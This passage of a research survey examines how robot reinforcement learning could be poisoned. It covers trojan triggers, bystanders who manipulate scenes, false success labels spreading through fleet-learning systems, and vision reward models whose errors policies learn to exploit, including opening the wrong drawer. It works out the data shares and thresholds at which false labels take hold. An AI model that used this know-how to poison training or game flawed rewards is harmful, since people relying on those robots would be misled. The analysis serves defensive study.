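The trojan is also not always well hidden. In Pong with a CNN, the victim's return against an opponent that never used the trigger fell from 18.9 after clean training to 15.3 at a trigger probability of 3% and 12.2 at 5%. At 1%, the return was almost unchanged, but the trigger worked only a third of the time. An appendix reports success rates of both 67.3% and 39.7% for the same trigger and response in Pong, which suggests either an error or large differences between training runs.

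Further training against normal opponents removed little of the trojan. After 128,000 extra steps, the success rate in Surround had fallen from 83.2% to 69.5%.

An attacker can also plant a trojan through a teammate. In a four-player volleyball version of Pong, the attacker's agent was the victim's teammate and played badly to penalise it whenever it ignored the trigger. The attack worked 42% of the time at a trigger probability of 3%. In Simple Push, a game with continuous movements, the trigger worked 78% of the time, but the victim's return without the trigger fell from −24.4 to −42.7, which its owner might notice.

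### What people near a robot can change

Bystanders, customers and co-workers can affect different parts of a robot's learning problem:

| What a person does | What it changes in the MDP |
|---|---|
| Moves objects before an attempt | The starting state |
| Moves objects during an attempt | The transitions |
| Blocks the robot | The transitions, and the reward if the task penalises delay or closeness to people |
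| Helps the robot or steps aside | The transitions |
| Gives ratings or corrections | The reward |
| Wears or displays something | The observations |

A person who supplies the success labels, or who can fool a camera system that judges success, has more direct control over the reward.

Obstruction makes one choice less valuable than another. Suppose a robot earns a reward of 1 when it reaches its goal, and it can take a route of 10 steps or one of 14. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the routes are worth 0.35 and 0.23. If a person delays the robot by 10 steps on the short route, that attempt is worth only 0.12. The robot learns to prefer the long route if the person delays more than about 53% of its attempts on the short one. This preference is correct while the person keeps delaying the robot, but it becomes a mistake after the person leaves and lasts until the robot has tried the short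 route often enough to correct its estimate.

*SidewalkBench* (2026) tested navigation systems that had already finished training. A single standing pedestrian lowered their average success rate from 37.2% to 30.6%.

A robot that people help during training can learn to rely on that help. *Learning Social Robot Navigation By Sensing Human Legs* (2026) guards against this by training the robot in a simulator where pedestrians ignore it, so that it learns to avoid them itself. When a robot trains among real people, someone who always steps aside may teach it to expect everyone to do so.

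Feedback can change the reward even by accident. *Physical Interaction as Communication* (2021) simulates a person who pushes a robot arm to bring a cup closer to a table and unintentionally moves it closer to themselves as well. The robot treats both movements as information about its objective, so the person has to push again to undo the unintended change.

A poster or a patterned jacket might affect what a robot learns even if it has nothing to do with the task. In *Adversarial Cheap Talk*, Lu, Willi and colleagues (2022) prove that irrelevant signals cannot affect a learner that keeps a separate table entry for every state, if the learner starts with no preference between signals. Neural networks reuse the same parameters across states, and signals chosen by an attacker stopped some of them from learning simple simulated tasks. But the attacker had to train more than eight million learners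 to find those signals for the pole-balancing task.

### Which assumptions fail outside a game

In *Fox in the Henhouse*, the victim's reward depends directly on the attacker, because each player gains the points the other loses. A robot that stocks shelves gets no reward from a customer's loss, so the customer can only make its job easier or harder. The paper's model fits better when the robot's reward depends on how people respond, for example when it hands them objects or is penalized for coming too close.

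The attack also needs repeated exposure. A Pong player that chooses at random among the three effective moves stands still for four steps in a row about once in 81 triggers, so early in training the attacker seldom gets a chance to reward that response. A co-worker may meet a robot every day, but a passer-by meets it a few times at most. If 96 robots share a policy and contribute equal amounts of training data, a person who works near one of them can affect only about 1% of the data. This may still be enough if that 1% includes most of the robots' experience of a rare situation, just as a few false labels were enough to promote a rarely tried grip.

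People would also know less than the simulated attackers. Mohammadi and colleagues' attacker needs a model of the task or a simulated learner to practise against. Liu and colleagues' attacker does not need to know the victim's algorithm, but it practises the game beforehand and keeps track of the score. A person in a shop can see what a robot does, but usually not which attempts it will learn from, what reward it received or when its policy was updated. People also can't repeat a movement as exactly as a program.

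Finally, the attack is poisoning only if the robot learns from these encounters. If its policy is fixed, the attack is evasion. Lim and Soh (2022) show that evasion attacks of this kind can transfer between trained policies, so an attacker does not need access to the policy it targets.

### Experiments with people and physical robots

No published experiment appears to have poisoned a physical robot's reinforcement learning through people's behaviour. *A Human-Centered Safe Robot Reinforcement Learning Framework with Interactive Behaviors* (2023) includes people who deliberately mislead a robot's training among the open problems. *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues, 2026) reviews 20 studies of robots that learn from people, most with fewer than 25 participants, and discusses bad feedback as noise or bias.

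Some experiments come close to this kind of poisoning. In *Robot gains Social Intelligence through Multimodal Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Qureshi, Nakamura and colleagues (2017) put a Pepper robot in a cafeteria and other shared spaces for 14 days. It could wait, look at people, wave or offer a handshake. Offering a handshake earned it 1 if someone shook its hand and −0.1 if nobody did, and the other actions earned 0, so passers-by determined its reward.

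Counting only the immediate reward, the average reward for offering a hand is positive if more than 1 in 11 people accept. Suppose that 60 of the robot's first 100 offers in a given situation succeeded. People would then have to refuse more than 560 further offers in that situation to make the average negative, and the robot took only about 1,000 actions of any kind per day. With a penalty of −1, more than half of people would have to accept to keep the average positive, and just over 20 further refusals would make it negative. Raising the penalty for rejection therefore makes this robot much easier to discourage from offering its hand.

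*Real-World Human-Robot Collaborative Reinforcement Learning* (Shafti, Tjomsland and colleagues, 2020) came closer to the two-agent model. A person and a UR10 robot arm tilted a tray to roll a ball into a hole, each controlling one direction of tilt. Seven people started with the same partly trained policy and practised for 80 trials. The resulting policies differed widely. One participant did badly with the policy trained in their own sessions, but about as well as anyone with a policy that another person had trained.

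The researchers conclude that success depends heavily on how a participant behaves during training. But each of the seven participants trained only one policy, so chance may explain part of the difference in their results. None of them was trying to teach the robot anything harmful.

Deliberate interference can even improve learning. In *Robot Learning via Human Adversarial Games* (2019), people tried to make a simulated arm fail, and its grasps became more robust. The arm was still rewarded for grasps that held, so under interference firm grasps earned more reward than weak ones. To poison the arm's learning, people would have had to disturb good grasps more than bad ones.

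People sometimes interfere with robots in public without any such plan. In *Too good to be true* (2024), a study of how passers-by react to gifts from a Nao robot, 21 people stole its cookies and eight repeatedly pressed its power button.

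## Robot fleets that learn from success labels

When many robots pool their attempts to train a shared policy, a false label from one robot can change how all of them behave. Without this pooling, a person who misleads one robot usually affects only that robot. Two systems published in 2026 train physical robots this way. Wang and colleagues introduced Learning While Deploying (LWD), and *Learning from Fleet Experience* introduced Collective Experience Learning (CEL). The robot maker AgiBot took part in both.

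Neither paper reports an attack or measures the effect of wrong labels, so any claim about that effect is an inference from the published learning rules. The same is true of RECAP, a 2025 method by Amin and colleagues that retrains a policy in rounds.

### A false success in Learning While Deploying

LWD trains one policy for eight tasks on 16 two-armed robots. Four robots share the four grocery tasks, and three work on each of the long tasks: brewing tea, making juice, mixing a cocktail and packing shoes. A run lasts four hours and yields about 60 robot-hours of new attempts. The average score was 0.95, compared with 0.76 for a policy trained only on demonstrations.

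If a robot spills the tea at the end of a five-minute attempt but the attempt is labelled a success, the last record holds a reward of 1 instead of 0.

The critic estimates the Q-value of each one-second group of movements and learns from this reward. It makes two estimates, and LWD uses the lower one to guard against overestimation. This helps when the two estimates have different errors, but a false label gives both the same wrong target, so taking the lower one offers little protection.

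The mislabelled spill's effect on the critic depends on how much it resembles other spills. If nine similar spills have correct labels and the critic can't distinguish the ten, it learns a value near their average label, 0.1. If the mislabelled spill looks different, perhaps because the robot held the pot by its lid, the critic can learn a value near 1 for that movement alone.

A second network predicts how the critic's values are spread over the actions recorded in each state. The training target for the preceding second uses a high quantile of this spread instead of its average:

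target = reward + γ³⁰ · (τ-quantile of the values in the next state)

The exponent in γ³⁰ is the number of movements in a group, and γ³⁰ is close to 1. During the live run, τ falls linearly from 0.9 to 0.6 as the second network's uncertainty rises from 0 to 1. When τ is 0.9, only about the best tenth of the recorded actions have values above the target.

The quantile works as a threshold. Suppose the critic gives falsely labelled actions in a state a value of 1 and all others a value of 0. As long as the falsely labelled actions make up less than 10% of the total, the 0.9-quantile stays at 0 and they add nothing to the target. Above 10%, the quantile jumps to 1, whereas an average would rise gradually with their share.

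Uncertainty lowers τ, which raises the threshold. In the offline stage, before the robots start work, τ began at 0.6 and averaged 0.52, which implies an uncertainty of about 0.27. The same uncertainty during the live run would put τ at 0.82 and the threshold at 18%. One false success in a common situation would then have little effect at this step. In a rare situation, it might be one of only five recorded actions, or 20%, and cross the threshold alone. A few flipped labels can promote a rarely tried grip in much the same way.

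False failures are less effective at changing the target. Where most actions lead to success, the target stays high until 82% to 90% of those actions count as failures.

A false value also takes time to spread back through an attempt. During the live run, each target uses the value estimated one group of movements ahead, so the false value passes back through about 300 decisions one at a time, except where it spreads directly between states that the network treats as similar. If the attempt were later added to the stored data for another run, the false value would spread faster, because offline training on long tasks uses values estimated ten groups ahead.

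The last step is the policy update, which does not copy the recorded movements. A fixed reference policy, trained on demonstrations, proposes movements for each state, and the critic indicates how to adjust them. The ideal result is

new probability ∝ reference probability · exp(Q/λ)

with λ = 2. A false success can raise an action's Q-value by about 1 at most, which multiplies the action's odds by e^0.5, or 1.65. If the reference policy makes a certain mistake 5% of the time, false labels could raise this to about 8%. They could do little to promote a movement that the reference policy almost never makes.

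This limit applies to a single decision, and a long attempt has hundreds, so it restricts the whole attempt less than it might seem to. Under the same rule, training on real outcomes raised the average score on the long tasks from 0.68 to 0.91.

The central computer publishes a new policy every 50 training steps. In an eight-hour test with 16 robots, a finished attempt took a median of 41 seconds to become available for training, and a new policy took 38 seconds to reach a robot. A false label could therefore start to influence the whole fleet within minutes. But the robots made 1,604 attempts in that test, so a single label would normally have very little influence.

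### A false success in Collective Experience Learning

CEL has no critic. People first train the policy with demonstrations and corrections. The robots then attempt the task on their own, and operators label each attempt as a success or failure. The policy imitates the actions in successful attempts. It doesn't imitate failed attempts, which are used only to determine which parts of the successes it practises most.

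The largest test used 96 robots to pack phones. Each robot had to put a phone, its case, a manual, a cable and a charger into a box and close the lid. On two robots that had not supplied training data, the success rate rose from 79.2% to 98.3%.

After a failure, the software takes a clip of up to three seconds that ends a third of a second before the attempt does. It compares the clip's camera images and joint positions with the stored successes and finds the best-matching stretch in each. It keeps the ten closest matches, extends each by a second at both ends, and raises the priority of the actions they contain:

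new priority = 0.88 · old priority + share of the action group inside a retrieved stretch

New successes start with a priority of 0.5. Training draws one-second groups of actions in proportion to their priority.

If the lid topples off the box at the end of an attempt and the operator labels the attempt a success, the policy imitates the movements that toppled the lid. Correct labels on similar failures would lower the critic's inflated estimate in LWD, but they have no such effect in CEL because its policy never trains on the actions of an attempt labelled a failure.

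Correct labels may even make the problem worse. When the lid topples in another robot's attempt, the last seconds probably look more like the mislabelled attempt than like a genuine success, in which the lid stays on. The software would then retrieve the mislabelled stretch and raise its priority. The one-second extension would also add the final moments that the search clip leaves out.

A single retrieval raises an action's priority from 0.5 to 1.44, while the priority of actions that were not retrieved falls to 0.44. If the retrieved action is a mistake, the policy then practises it 3.3 times as often as an action that was not retrieved. After five retrievals in a row, the ratio is about 16. Retrieval strongly affected learning in the paper's own tests with 16 robots, where phone packing reached 86.7% with retrieval and 64.2% without it.

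One false success can take only one of the ten places, and genuine successes would probably fill the rest. Ten similar false successes could take all ten, and every new failure of that kind would then train the policy to repeat it.

The share of the data this requires depends on whether the search covers all the training processes' data or only one's. Each process keeps a rolling window of 350,000 frames, or about 100 phone-packing attempts. At the paper's ratio of one process to four robots, the largest fleet would have 24 processes. Ten attempts are about 0.4% of the successes in all the windows together, but 10% of those in one window. *Learning from Fleet Experience* describes both a collective buffer and a separate store that each process samples from, so either figure could apply.

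The harm also depends on why the attempt failed. Under the paper's test rules, a robot fails at phone packing if it makes no progress for more than eight seconds or does the steps in the wrong order. Imitating a slow but otherwise correct attempt would do much less damage than imitating one that topples the lid. Even in a bad attempt, most of the steps before the failure may be worth learning.

Old successes leave the window as new ones arrive. The 96 robots made 9,834 attempts in about seven working hours, so a false success would stay in the window for roughly two hours. Its effect on the policy could last longer, because training continues from the current policy.

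### A false failure in Collective Experience Learning

If an operator labels a good attempt a failure, the policy loses one of about 2,400 examples. The software also uses the attempt's last seconds as a search clip. The clip shows a properly closed box, so the search retrieves the endings of other successful attempts, and the policy trains more on something it can already do. This extra training priority halves after five or six further retrievals.

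Marking a single success as a failure therefore wastes some training but gives the policy nothing bad to imitate. Many such false labels could do more harm if they followed a pattern. In the paper's clothes-folding task, robots practised with pink, green and blue garments. Someone who marked every successful fold of a green garment as a failure would remove all the green examples, and the policy might get worse at folding them.

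### RECAP and the strict T-shirt test

Unlike CEL, RECAP also trains on the actions of failed attempts. It tags an action as positive if the action's advantage exceeds a cut-off, and it calculates the advantage from the predictions of its value network:

advantage = rewards over the next 50 steps + predicted value after them − predicted value now

Fifty steps last one second. Amin and colleagues usually set the cut-off so that about 40% of actions in new attempts get a positive tag. After training, the robot runs the policy with the tag set to positive.

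Suppose a robot folds a T-shirt with the collar facing down when it should face up, and the labeller marks the attempt as a success. The value network learns that a shirt in this position is close to success. If its predictions for this position rise enough, movements that turn the collar down get a positive tag, including those in other attempts that look similar. One false label among the 300 attempts in a round of T-shirt folding would probably not raise the predictions enough, because the network also learns from correctly labelled attempts with the same ending.

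When a person takes over the robot to correct it, RECAP always tags the person's movements as positive, so a false label can't change that tag. But an operator who deliberately moved the robot badly would teach it those movements without falsifying any label.

One of the paper's experiments gives some idea of how far labels can steer a robot. It used a stricter definition of success, under which the collar had to be centred and facing up. The starting policy often failed this test, but after two rounds of 600 attempts each, the robot passed it 97% of the time.

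An attacker who reversed the rule might be able to teach the robot the opposite. But the strict rule applied to every label, so the experiment does not show how few false labels would be enough. The labels also may not account for everything the robot learned. According to the main text, it learned without human corrections, but the appendix lists 658 attempts with corrections for the same experiment.

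RECAP leaves more time to catch a false label, because its robots keep the same policy until the next round. In LWD and CEL, a false label may have changed the policy before anyone reviews the label. Deleting it would not undo that change, so the owner would have to restore an earlier saved policy or rely on later data to correct the current one.

### Who labels the attempts, and where

| | LWD | CEL | RECAP |
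|---|---|---|---|
| Who labels training attempts | Not stated | Operators | People, role not stated |
| Checks on those labels | None described | None described | None described |
| Where the robots learned | Shop-like shelves and work tables | One data-collection site | Robot stations, and a factory for box assembly |
| When the robots get a new policy | Every 50 training steps | Every 500 training steps | After each round |

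All three papers give more detail on how finished policies were scored than on how training data was labeled. Wang and colleagues had trained evaluators score the long tasks with a written rubric. Amin and colleagues asked raters to judge several aspects of each attempt and combined the answers into one success label. Neither paper reports that a second person reviewed the training labels.

The data systems check for technical faults. When a CEL robot restarts, the software discards any action computed from an observation made before the restart. LWD retries failed uploads until the record of each robot attempt reaches storage. These checks keep the records complete and consistent, but they would not detect a false label.

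Unusual success rates would not reliably reveal a bad labeller. In the 96-robot run, two robots succeeded in most of their attempts and two others failed in most, and *Learning from Fleet Experience* does not suggest that incorrect labels were the cause.

None of the papers describes robots learning among members of the public. CEL's robots worked at a single site, where operators reset the scenes and watched for safety problems. LWD's grocery tests varied the shelves and shop layouts, but the paper doesn't name a working shop or mention customers. On AgiBot's web page about the system, Wang and colleagues present a home kitchen assistant as the aim. RECAP's robots folded laundry in real homes, but this was to demonstrate a policy that had already been trained.

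These methods have come closest to ordinary use in factories. RECAP's box-assembly data came from a factory, and AgiBot has tested a separate reinforcement learning system on an active production line at the manufacturer Longcheer, according to The Robot Report's *AgiBot deploys its Real-World Reinforcement Learning system* (2025). Employees and contractors are the people best placed to falsify labels in these settings.

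### How much of the data one robot supplies

If all robots contribute equally, one robot supplies 6.25% of the new attempts in a fleet of 16 and about 1% in a fleet of 96. Real contributions are less even. In the 96-robot run, individual robots completed between 45 and 222 attempts, or 0.5% to 2.3% of the total.

Each robot supplies a much larger share of a task's new data when robots specialise. Three LWD robots worked on each long task, so each supplied about a third of its new data. The four grocery robots each supplied about a quarter of theirs. RECAP used three robots for box assembly and four for simple laundry, so one robot supplied a third of the data in each box-assembly round and a quarter in each laundry round.

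Older data dilutes these shares. LWD starts with 652.5 hours of stored data and draws about half of each training batch from it. The table assumes equal contributions and random sampling within both the old and new data.

| System and data | One robot's share of new data | Its share of all training samples |
|---|---|---|
| LWD, all tasks | 6.25% | 3.1% |
| LWD, one long task | 33% | 13% to 20% |
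| CEL, 16 robots | 6.25% | 6.25% of successes |
| CEL, 96 robots | 1% | 1% of successes |

The last column varies for the long tasks because the stored data contain 180 hours of juice-making but only 87 hours of cocktail-mixing. CEL's figures do not fall, because its buffer excludes the earlier demonstrations and corrections. CEL's figures are based on the assumption that all robots succeed equally often, and they leave out the priorities. The earlier data still affect CEL through its initial policy.

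New data fill half of each training batch in LWD, so the old data dilute them less than their volume suggests. By the end of a run, the robots have collected 60 hours of new data, and training samples each new hour about 11 times as often as an old one. After the first 15 minutes, the 16 robots have collected only about four hours. Training then samples each new attempt 15 times as often as it will at the end of the run, so a false label does more harm if it arrives early.

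The content of the old data matters too. About 35% of LWD's stored hours show unsuccessful behaviour, so the critic trains on many failures alongside any attempt falsely labelled a success. These failures offer little protection, however many there are, if none resembles the mislabelled attempt.

### Why these shares are not poisoning rates

Someone who controls one robot's labels could falsify at most that robot's share of the data. The number of false successes also depends on how often the robot fails. A robot in the 96-robot run made about 102 attempts on average. If ten of them failed, marking all ten as successes would falsify 0.1% of the fleet's labels. To add more false successes, the attacker would have to make the robot fail more often.

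The poisoning rate also depends on whether one counts attempts or records. An attacker who falsified the label of every attempt by one of LWD's 16 robots would affect 6.25% of new attempts. Each false label changes only the last record of an attempt, so if an attempt consists of 300 decisions, the attacker would alter about 0.02% of the records. This is close to the lowest rate for the TrojDRL trigger attack, 0.025%, but TrojDRL also altered the images, and LWD's updates stay tied to a fixed reference policy.

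In CEL, a single false success adds about 3,500 frames to the data that the policy imitates. The same kind of false label therefore looks hundreds of times larger in CEL than in LWD when measured by the number of records. The attacker does the same thing in both systems, but they use the label differently.

Counting robots can also understate the risk, because one person may label the attempts of several robots. An operator who labelled for 12 robots in a fleet of 96 would control an eighth of the labels. *Learning from Fleet Experience* does not report how many operators took part.

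Future fleets may be far larger. AgiBot expects to ship 40,000 to 50,000 robots in 2026, according to the Shanghai government's *Humanoid robots to see 'large-scale deployment'* (2026). These robots may not share a policy or learn from their own attempts. If 10,000 of them did both, one robot would supply only 0.01% of the data. But if only three of the 10,000 performed a particular task, each would supply a third of that task's new data. People could hardly label every attempt by so many robots, so the owner would probably leave much of the labelling to software. A single flaw in that software could mislabel attempts across the whole fleet.

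## When a vision model judges whether the robot succeeded

Software that labels robots' attempts must rely on sensor data, usually camera images. A visual reward model is a network that uses these images to score an attempt's progress or success. Older success classifiers handled one task each. The reward models of 2026 build on vision-language models, large networks that process images and text together, so a single model can score many tasks from written instructions.

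An attacker who can't edit the stored labels may still be able to fool the vision model by arranging the objects in front of the camera so that a failed attempt looks like a success. The software then records the false success itself, so a search for edited records won't find it.

### From video to reward

In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) trained two models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, to score a robot's attempt from 1 to 5 based on the instruction and a video of the whole attempt. A score of 1 means the robot made no progress towards the goal, 4 means it missed one minor requirement, and 5 means it met every requirement.

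Public robot datasets consist mostly of successful demonstrations, so the team had to manufacture failures. They paired some videos with a different instruction, so that a robot putting a pepper in a pot counted as failing to put it on a shelf. They also cut some videos off before the robot had finished. Combined with the original demonstrations and a set of robot trials that people had scored, these made 45,072 training examples. Without the manufactured failures, the smaller model's average error rose from 0.85 to 1.45 points.

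On 2,831 test examples checked by people, the larger model's scores were off by 0.67 points on average, the lowest error of the 22 models tested. That error is still large if only a 5 counts as success, because scoring a near miss one point too high labels it a success.

*ROBOMETER* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) presents a model with 4 billion parameters that scores an attempt while it is still going on. The model receives the instruction and eight frames from the video so far. After each frame, small added networks use the model's internal state to estimate the progress made and the probability that the task is complete. For a successful demonstration of T frames, the training target for progress at frame t is t/T.

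That rule doesn't work for failed attempts, so Robometer also learns from comparisons. It is trained to pick which of two videos better fulfils the instruction. The worse video may show a failure, a different task, or a success played partly backwards. Liang and colleagues trained it on more than a million recordings of people and 21 kinds of robot. They then tested how well it ranked failed, partly successful and successful attempts in new settings. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no better than chance, Robometer scored 0.64, and the two RoboReward models 0.50 and 0.47.

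### Results on real robots

Both teams used their models to train physical robot arms, starting from policies that usually failed. The table gives success rates over 20 trials.

| Task | Before | Source of reward | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put a toy monkey on a towel | 5% | RoboReward, 8 billion | 50% |
| | | Person | 75% |
| Open a drawer | 10% | RoboReward, 8 billion | 80% |
| | | Person | 90% |
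| Move a bowl from a rack to the table | 20% | Robometer | 85% |
| | | RoboReward, 4 billion | 55% |
| Put corn in a pot, then put on the lid | 20% | Robometer | 70% |
| | | RoboReward, 4 billion | 20% |

With so few trials, chance could explain some of the gaps, such as the one between 50% and 75%. But the models can replace a human labeller for some tasks.

In the bowl task, Liang and colleagues also counted how often each model was right when it labeled a result a success. RoboReward was right 6 times and wrong 45 times, often because the robot had picked up another object. Robometer was right all 18 times. In the corn task, RoboReward often gave the top score when the robot dropped the corn near the pot, and the robot learned to drop it in various parts of the dish rack.

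The policy trained with RoboReward improved its success rate on the bowl task from 20% to 55%, although seven out of eight declared successes were false. A rising success rate is therefore weak evidence that the rewards are correct.

### Better at the task, and more often wrong

*CRITICHACK* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, October 2026) examined what else a policy learns from these models. (This is a different team from the one whose robots learned from small success classifiers.) In the main experiment, a simulated arm has to open the middle drawer of a cabinet by at least 54 mm. The upper drawer starts partly open. If the robot fails at its task and opens the upper drawer more than 20 mm further, the researchers count a wrong-object failure. They took these outcomes from the simulator's records, which the reward models never received.

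Each training run consisted of 40 rounds of 126 attempts. In the main runs, the only reward was the model's score at the end of each attempt. Control runs used the true reward, the simulator's measurement of how far the middle drawer had opened. The researchers tested every policy from the same 512 starting conditions. They also ran some policies on a physical Franka arm, without further training, for 120 trials per row of the table.

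| Reward used in training | Runs | Success, simulated | Wrong drawer, simulated | Success, physical | Wrong drawer, physical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | – | 17.2% | 14.1% | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Robometer | 5 | 27.4% | 25.0% | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| RoboReward, 8 billion | 3 | 23.1% | 25.7% | not tested | not tested |
| True reward | 5 | 31.1% | 15.7% | 20.0% | 10.0% |

Every Robometer run raised both the success rate and the wrong-drawer rate. The true reward raised the success rate more and left the wrong-drawer rate about the same. Luo and colleagues then added three more runs with each reward. Over all eight runs, the wrong-drawer rate was 8.3 percentage points higher with Robometer than with the true reward, a difference that would very rarely arise by chance. On the physical arm, the difference was 14.2 points, but the uncertainty range is about 4 to 25 points.

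Across five runs of a second experiment, which used a different drawer layout and starting policy, Robometer training turned 302 ordinary failures into successes and 189 into wrong-drawer failures.

Liang and colleagues count an attempt as a success when Robometer gives it a success probability above 0.6. In the drawer task, this threshold accepted 89% of wrong-drawer failures and only 73% of successes. Robometer seems to respond to the kind of task but not to which drawer the instruction names. When the researchers changed the instruction to "upper drawer", it still gave higher scores to attempts that opened the middle one. It produced no false positives in the bowl task, so its reliability evidently depends on the scene.

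### Why the usual checks pass

Before trusting a reward model, developers usually check that it scores successes above failures. Robometer passed. If we pick one success and one failure at random from the starting policy's attempts, the success has the higher score 85% of the time. But 352 of the 424 failures were ordinary ones, in which the robot achieved little, and these are easy to recognise. Successes outscored them 91.4% of the time, but outscored the 72 wrong-drawer failures only 53.9% of the time. The overall figure is a weighted average:

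(352/424) · 0.914 + (72/424) · 0.539 = 0.85

The second check is whether the robot's success rate rises during training, and it did. Luo and colleagues explain why with a formula for a policy that maximises its score while staying close to its starting behaviour:

new probability ∝ old probability · exp(score/β)

A smaller β allows a larger departure. The policy update in Learning While Deploying has the same form. While the departure is small, an outcome becomes more common if its average score is above the average for all the outcomes it can replace. Successes averaged 0.64, wrong-drawer failures 0.61 and all attempts together 0.32. Successes and wrong-drawer failures therefore both become more common, and ordinary failures, which averaged about 0.18, become less common.

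A rough calculation gives numbers similar to the experiment's. If every attempt gets the average score for its outcome and β is 0.5, successes rise from 17% to 30% and wrong-drawer failures from 14% to 23%. If wrong-drawer failures scored only 0.18, successes would rise to 34% and wrong-drawer failures would fall to 11%.

The formula requires only attempts by the starting policy, so Luo and colleagues could make predictions before training. In a second task, the robot had to put a red cube on a wooden block, with a decoy cube nearby. The starting policy chose a cube by its position, and Robometer scored stacks higher when they used the cube in the second position. The researchers predicted that training would favour the decoy if it was in that position. With a reddish decoy there, wrong stacks rose from 20% to 69%. When the two cubes swapped places, wrong stacks fell from 18% to 0% and success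 reached 88%.

Developers can use the same reasoning to test the reward model before training. They let the starting policy make a few hundred attempts, label the wrong-object failures, and compare the reward model's average score for them with its average for the outcomes these failures could replace. The test predicted correctly in all nine sets of runs, and seven of those predictions came before training. But the test requires someone to anticipate the relevant mistake.

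Luo and colleagues also found a fix for training in simulation. After each attempt, the software returns every object the instruction doesn't name to its starting position, renders the images again and has Robometer score the new images. Policies trained this way ended with 31.3% success and 16.0% wrong-drawer failures, almost the same as with the true reward. A robot learning in a real room can't reset the other objects before its attempt is scored, so it would need a different fix.

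### Scattered errors and repeatable ones

*Checking the Checkers* calls an error systematic if its likelihood depends on some property of the answer other than whether it was right, and random otherwise. A systematic false success is exploitable if the policy can produce that property often enough for training to reinforce it. A false success for opening the wrong drawer meets this definition.

*PAVE* (Zhao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested how random label errors affect a robot's learning. In its method, a critic compares groups of 20 movements and tags the best 30% for each task as positive and the rest as negative. The policy trains on both and then runs with the tag set to positive, as in RECAP. The researchers flipped some of the tags at random and measured success on two simulated benchmarks. These tags rate parts of an attempt, so they differ from an operator's success labels.

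| Tags on the robots' own attempts | LIBERO-Plus | RoboTwin Random |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 87.0% | 45.2% |
| 10% flipped | 83.8% | 42.4% |
| 20% flipped | 82.7% | 41.1% |
| All shuffled | 81.7% | 39.6% |

A loss of three or four points is large relative to the tags' total benefit. In the last row, which comes from a separate test, the tags carried no information at all, and the score on LIBERO-Plus fell by only 5.3 points. Flipping 10% of the tags therefore removed about 60% of their benefit, and flipping 20% removed about 80%. One reason is that positive tags are in the minority. If the flips fall evenly on both kinds, flipping 10% leaves 27% of the groups correctly tagged positive and 7% falsely tagged positive, so about a fifth of the positive examples are wrong.

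Random flips mostly remove the information in the labels. With shuffled tags, the policy scored about the same as one trained only on demonstrations, which reached 81.2%. Consistently wrong labels could do more harm. When Zhao and colleagues ran their normally trained policy with the tag set to negative, it scored 66.8%, so the tags can steer the policy well below its starting level. They warn that systematic errors, for example on rare movements that recover from a mistake, are a different risk from the one they tested, and they do not guarantee robustness.

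An example shows why repeatable errors are worse than random ones. Suppose a robot makes 1,000 attempts, 500 fail, and the reward model accepts 50 of the failures. If the 50 are scattered at random, every kind of failure earns an average reward of 0.1, compared with 1 for success. The policy moves away from all kinds of failure, and false successes become rarer as failures do.

Now suppose that the 50 are all the attempts in which the robot opened the wrong drawer. This mistake always receives a reward of 1, the same as a success and more than the other failures, so training makes it more common. The next 1,000 attempts then contain more than 50 false successes. In the drawer experiment, the wrong-drawer rate rose by more than three quarters even though the reward model stayed the same.

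*Checking the Checkers* collects results from language models that show the same contrast. One model learned mathematics with the rewards for 40% of the questions flipped and still reached 72.0% on a test, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. In another experiment, a checker wrongly accepted answers that contained the trigger "python", and accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a correct checker. However, a different model collapsed when random errors flipped the rewards for only 30% of the questions, and the policy didn't learn to use a trigger that worked only half the time. The trigger result suggests that a robot may learn little from an arrangement of objects that only occasionally makes the vision model report a false success.

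### Which sensors reveal a false success

A robot's owner might try to catch false successes by checking the vision model's judgment against other sensors. In *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?* (June 2026), Bedi tested how much the robot's joint movements reveal about whether an attempt failed. In simulation, a two-armed robot had to pass a cube from one arm to the other or insert a peg into a socket. Small random shifts in the object's position and angle, and changes in its friction, caused some attempts to fail.

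Bedi kept 500 attempts per task that a simple check of the joint readings had marked as successful, but 48% of the cube attempts and 32% of the peg attempts had failed. Bedi then trained two detectors to find these false successes. One used the speeds of the twelve arm joints over the whole attempt, and the other used only the object's position and apparent size in the final camera image. The table shows the share of false successes each detector caught in 150 test attempts per task.

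| Task | Joint speeds | Final image |
|---|---|---|
| Passing the cube | 97% | 99% |
| Inserting the peg | 65% | 94% |

In the peg task, the joint detector also rejected 19% of the genuine successes, compared with 1% for the image detector.

The joint detector would probably do worse on a real robot. The speeds in true and false successes differed by only about one part in a thousand. The detector could use this difference because the simulator added no sensor noise and repeated its movements almost exactly. Noise in real joint sensors would probably hide that difference. The cube result is also less impressive because a misplaced or dropped cube changes the load on the arm. In the peg task, the program that controlled the arms knew the peg's true position and adjusted to it, which left traces in the movement that another controller might not leave.

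Bedi concludes that catching such failures generally requires a camera or another sensor that observes the surroundings. However, the image detector's task was easy, since it only had to find a coloured object in clean simulated images, and the whole study used a single random seed. Robometer caught an average of 77% of failures in real videos from seven tasks. Liang and colleagues note that it has no information about contact forces or how firm a grip is, so it can miss a failure that isn't yet visible.

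The owner's best evidence of false successes comes from the camera, which is also the sensor that a person in the room can most easily influence.

### What someone who arranges the scene could do

None of these studies included an adversary, and the reward models made mistakes even though nobody had arranged the objects to cause them. The cube experiment comes closest to an attack, because the positions of two ordinary cubes determined whether the robot learned to stack the right one or the wrong one. A person who can choose which objects are near a robot's target, and where, might be able to do the same on purpose, without access to the robot's computers or a specially printed pattern. RoboReward and Robometer are public, so an attacker could find out in advance which mistakes they reward.

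The experiments suggest two limits on such an attack. The policy must already make the mistake at least occasionally, because training mostly makes existing behaviour more or less common. The starting policy opened the wrong drawer in 14% of attempts, and a robot that never touched the upper drawer would probably not have learned to open it. The attacker is also limited to behaviour that the reward model mistakes for success.

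The arrangement would also have to last. In the cube experiment, the decoy stood in the favoured position throughout a run of 5,040 attempts. In another version, the decoy stood in the same position but was blue in half of the attempts and reddish in the other half. Robometer distinguished the blue cube from the target more clearly, and this was enough to eliminate the wrong stacks. Training a fleet in many differently arranged places might protect it in the same way, unless one place supplies most of the data for a task.

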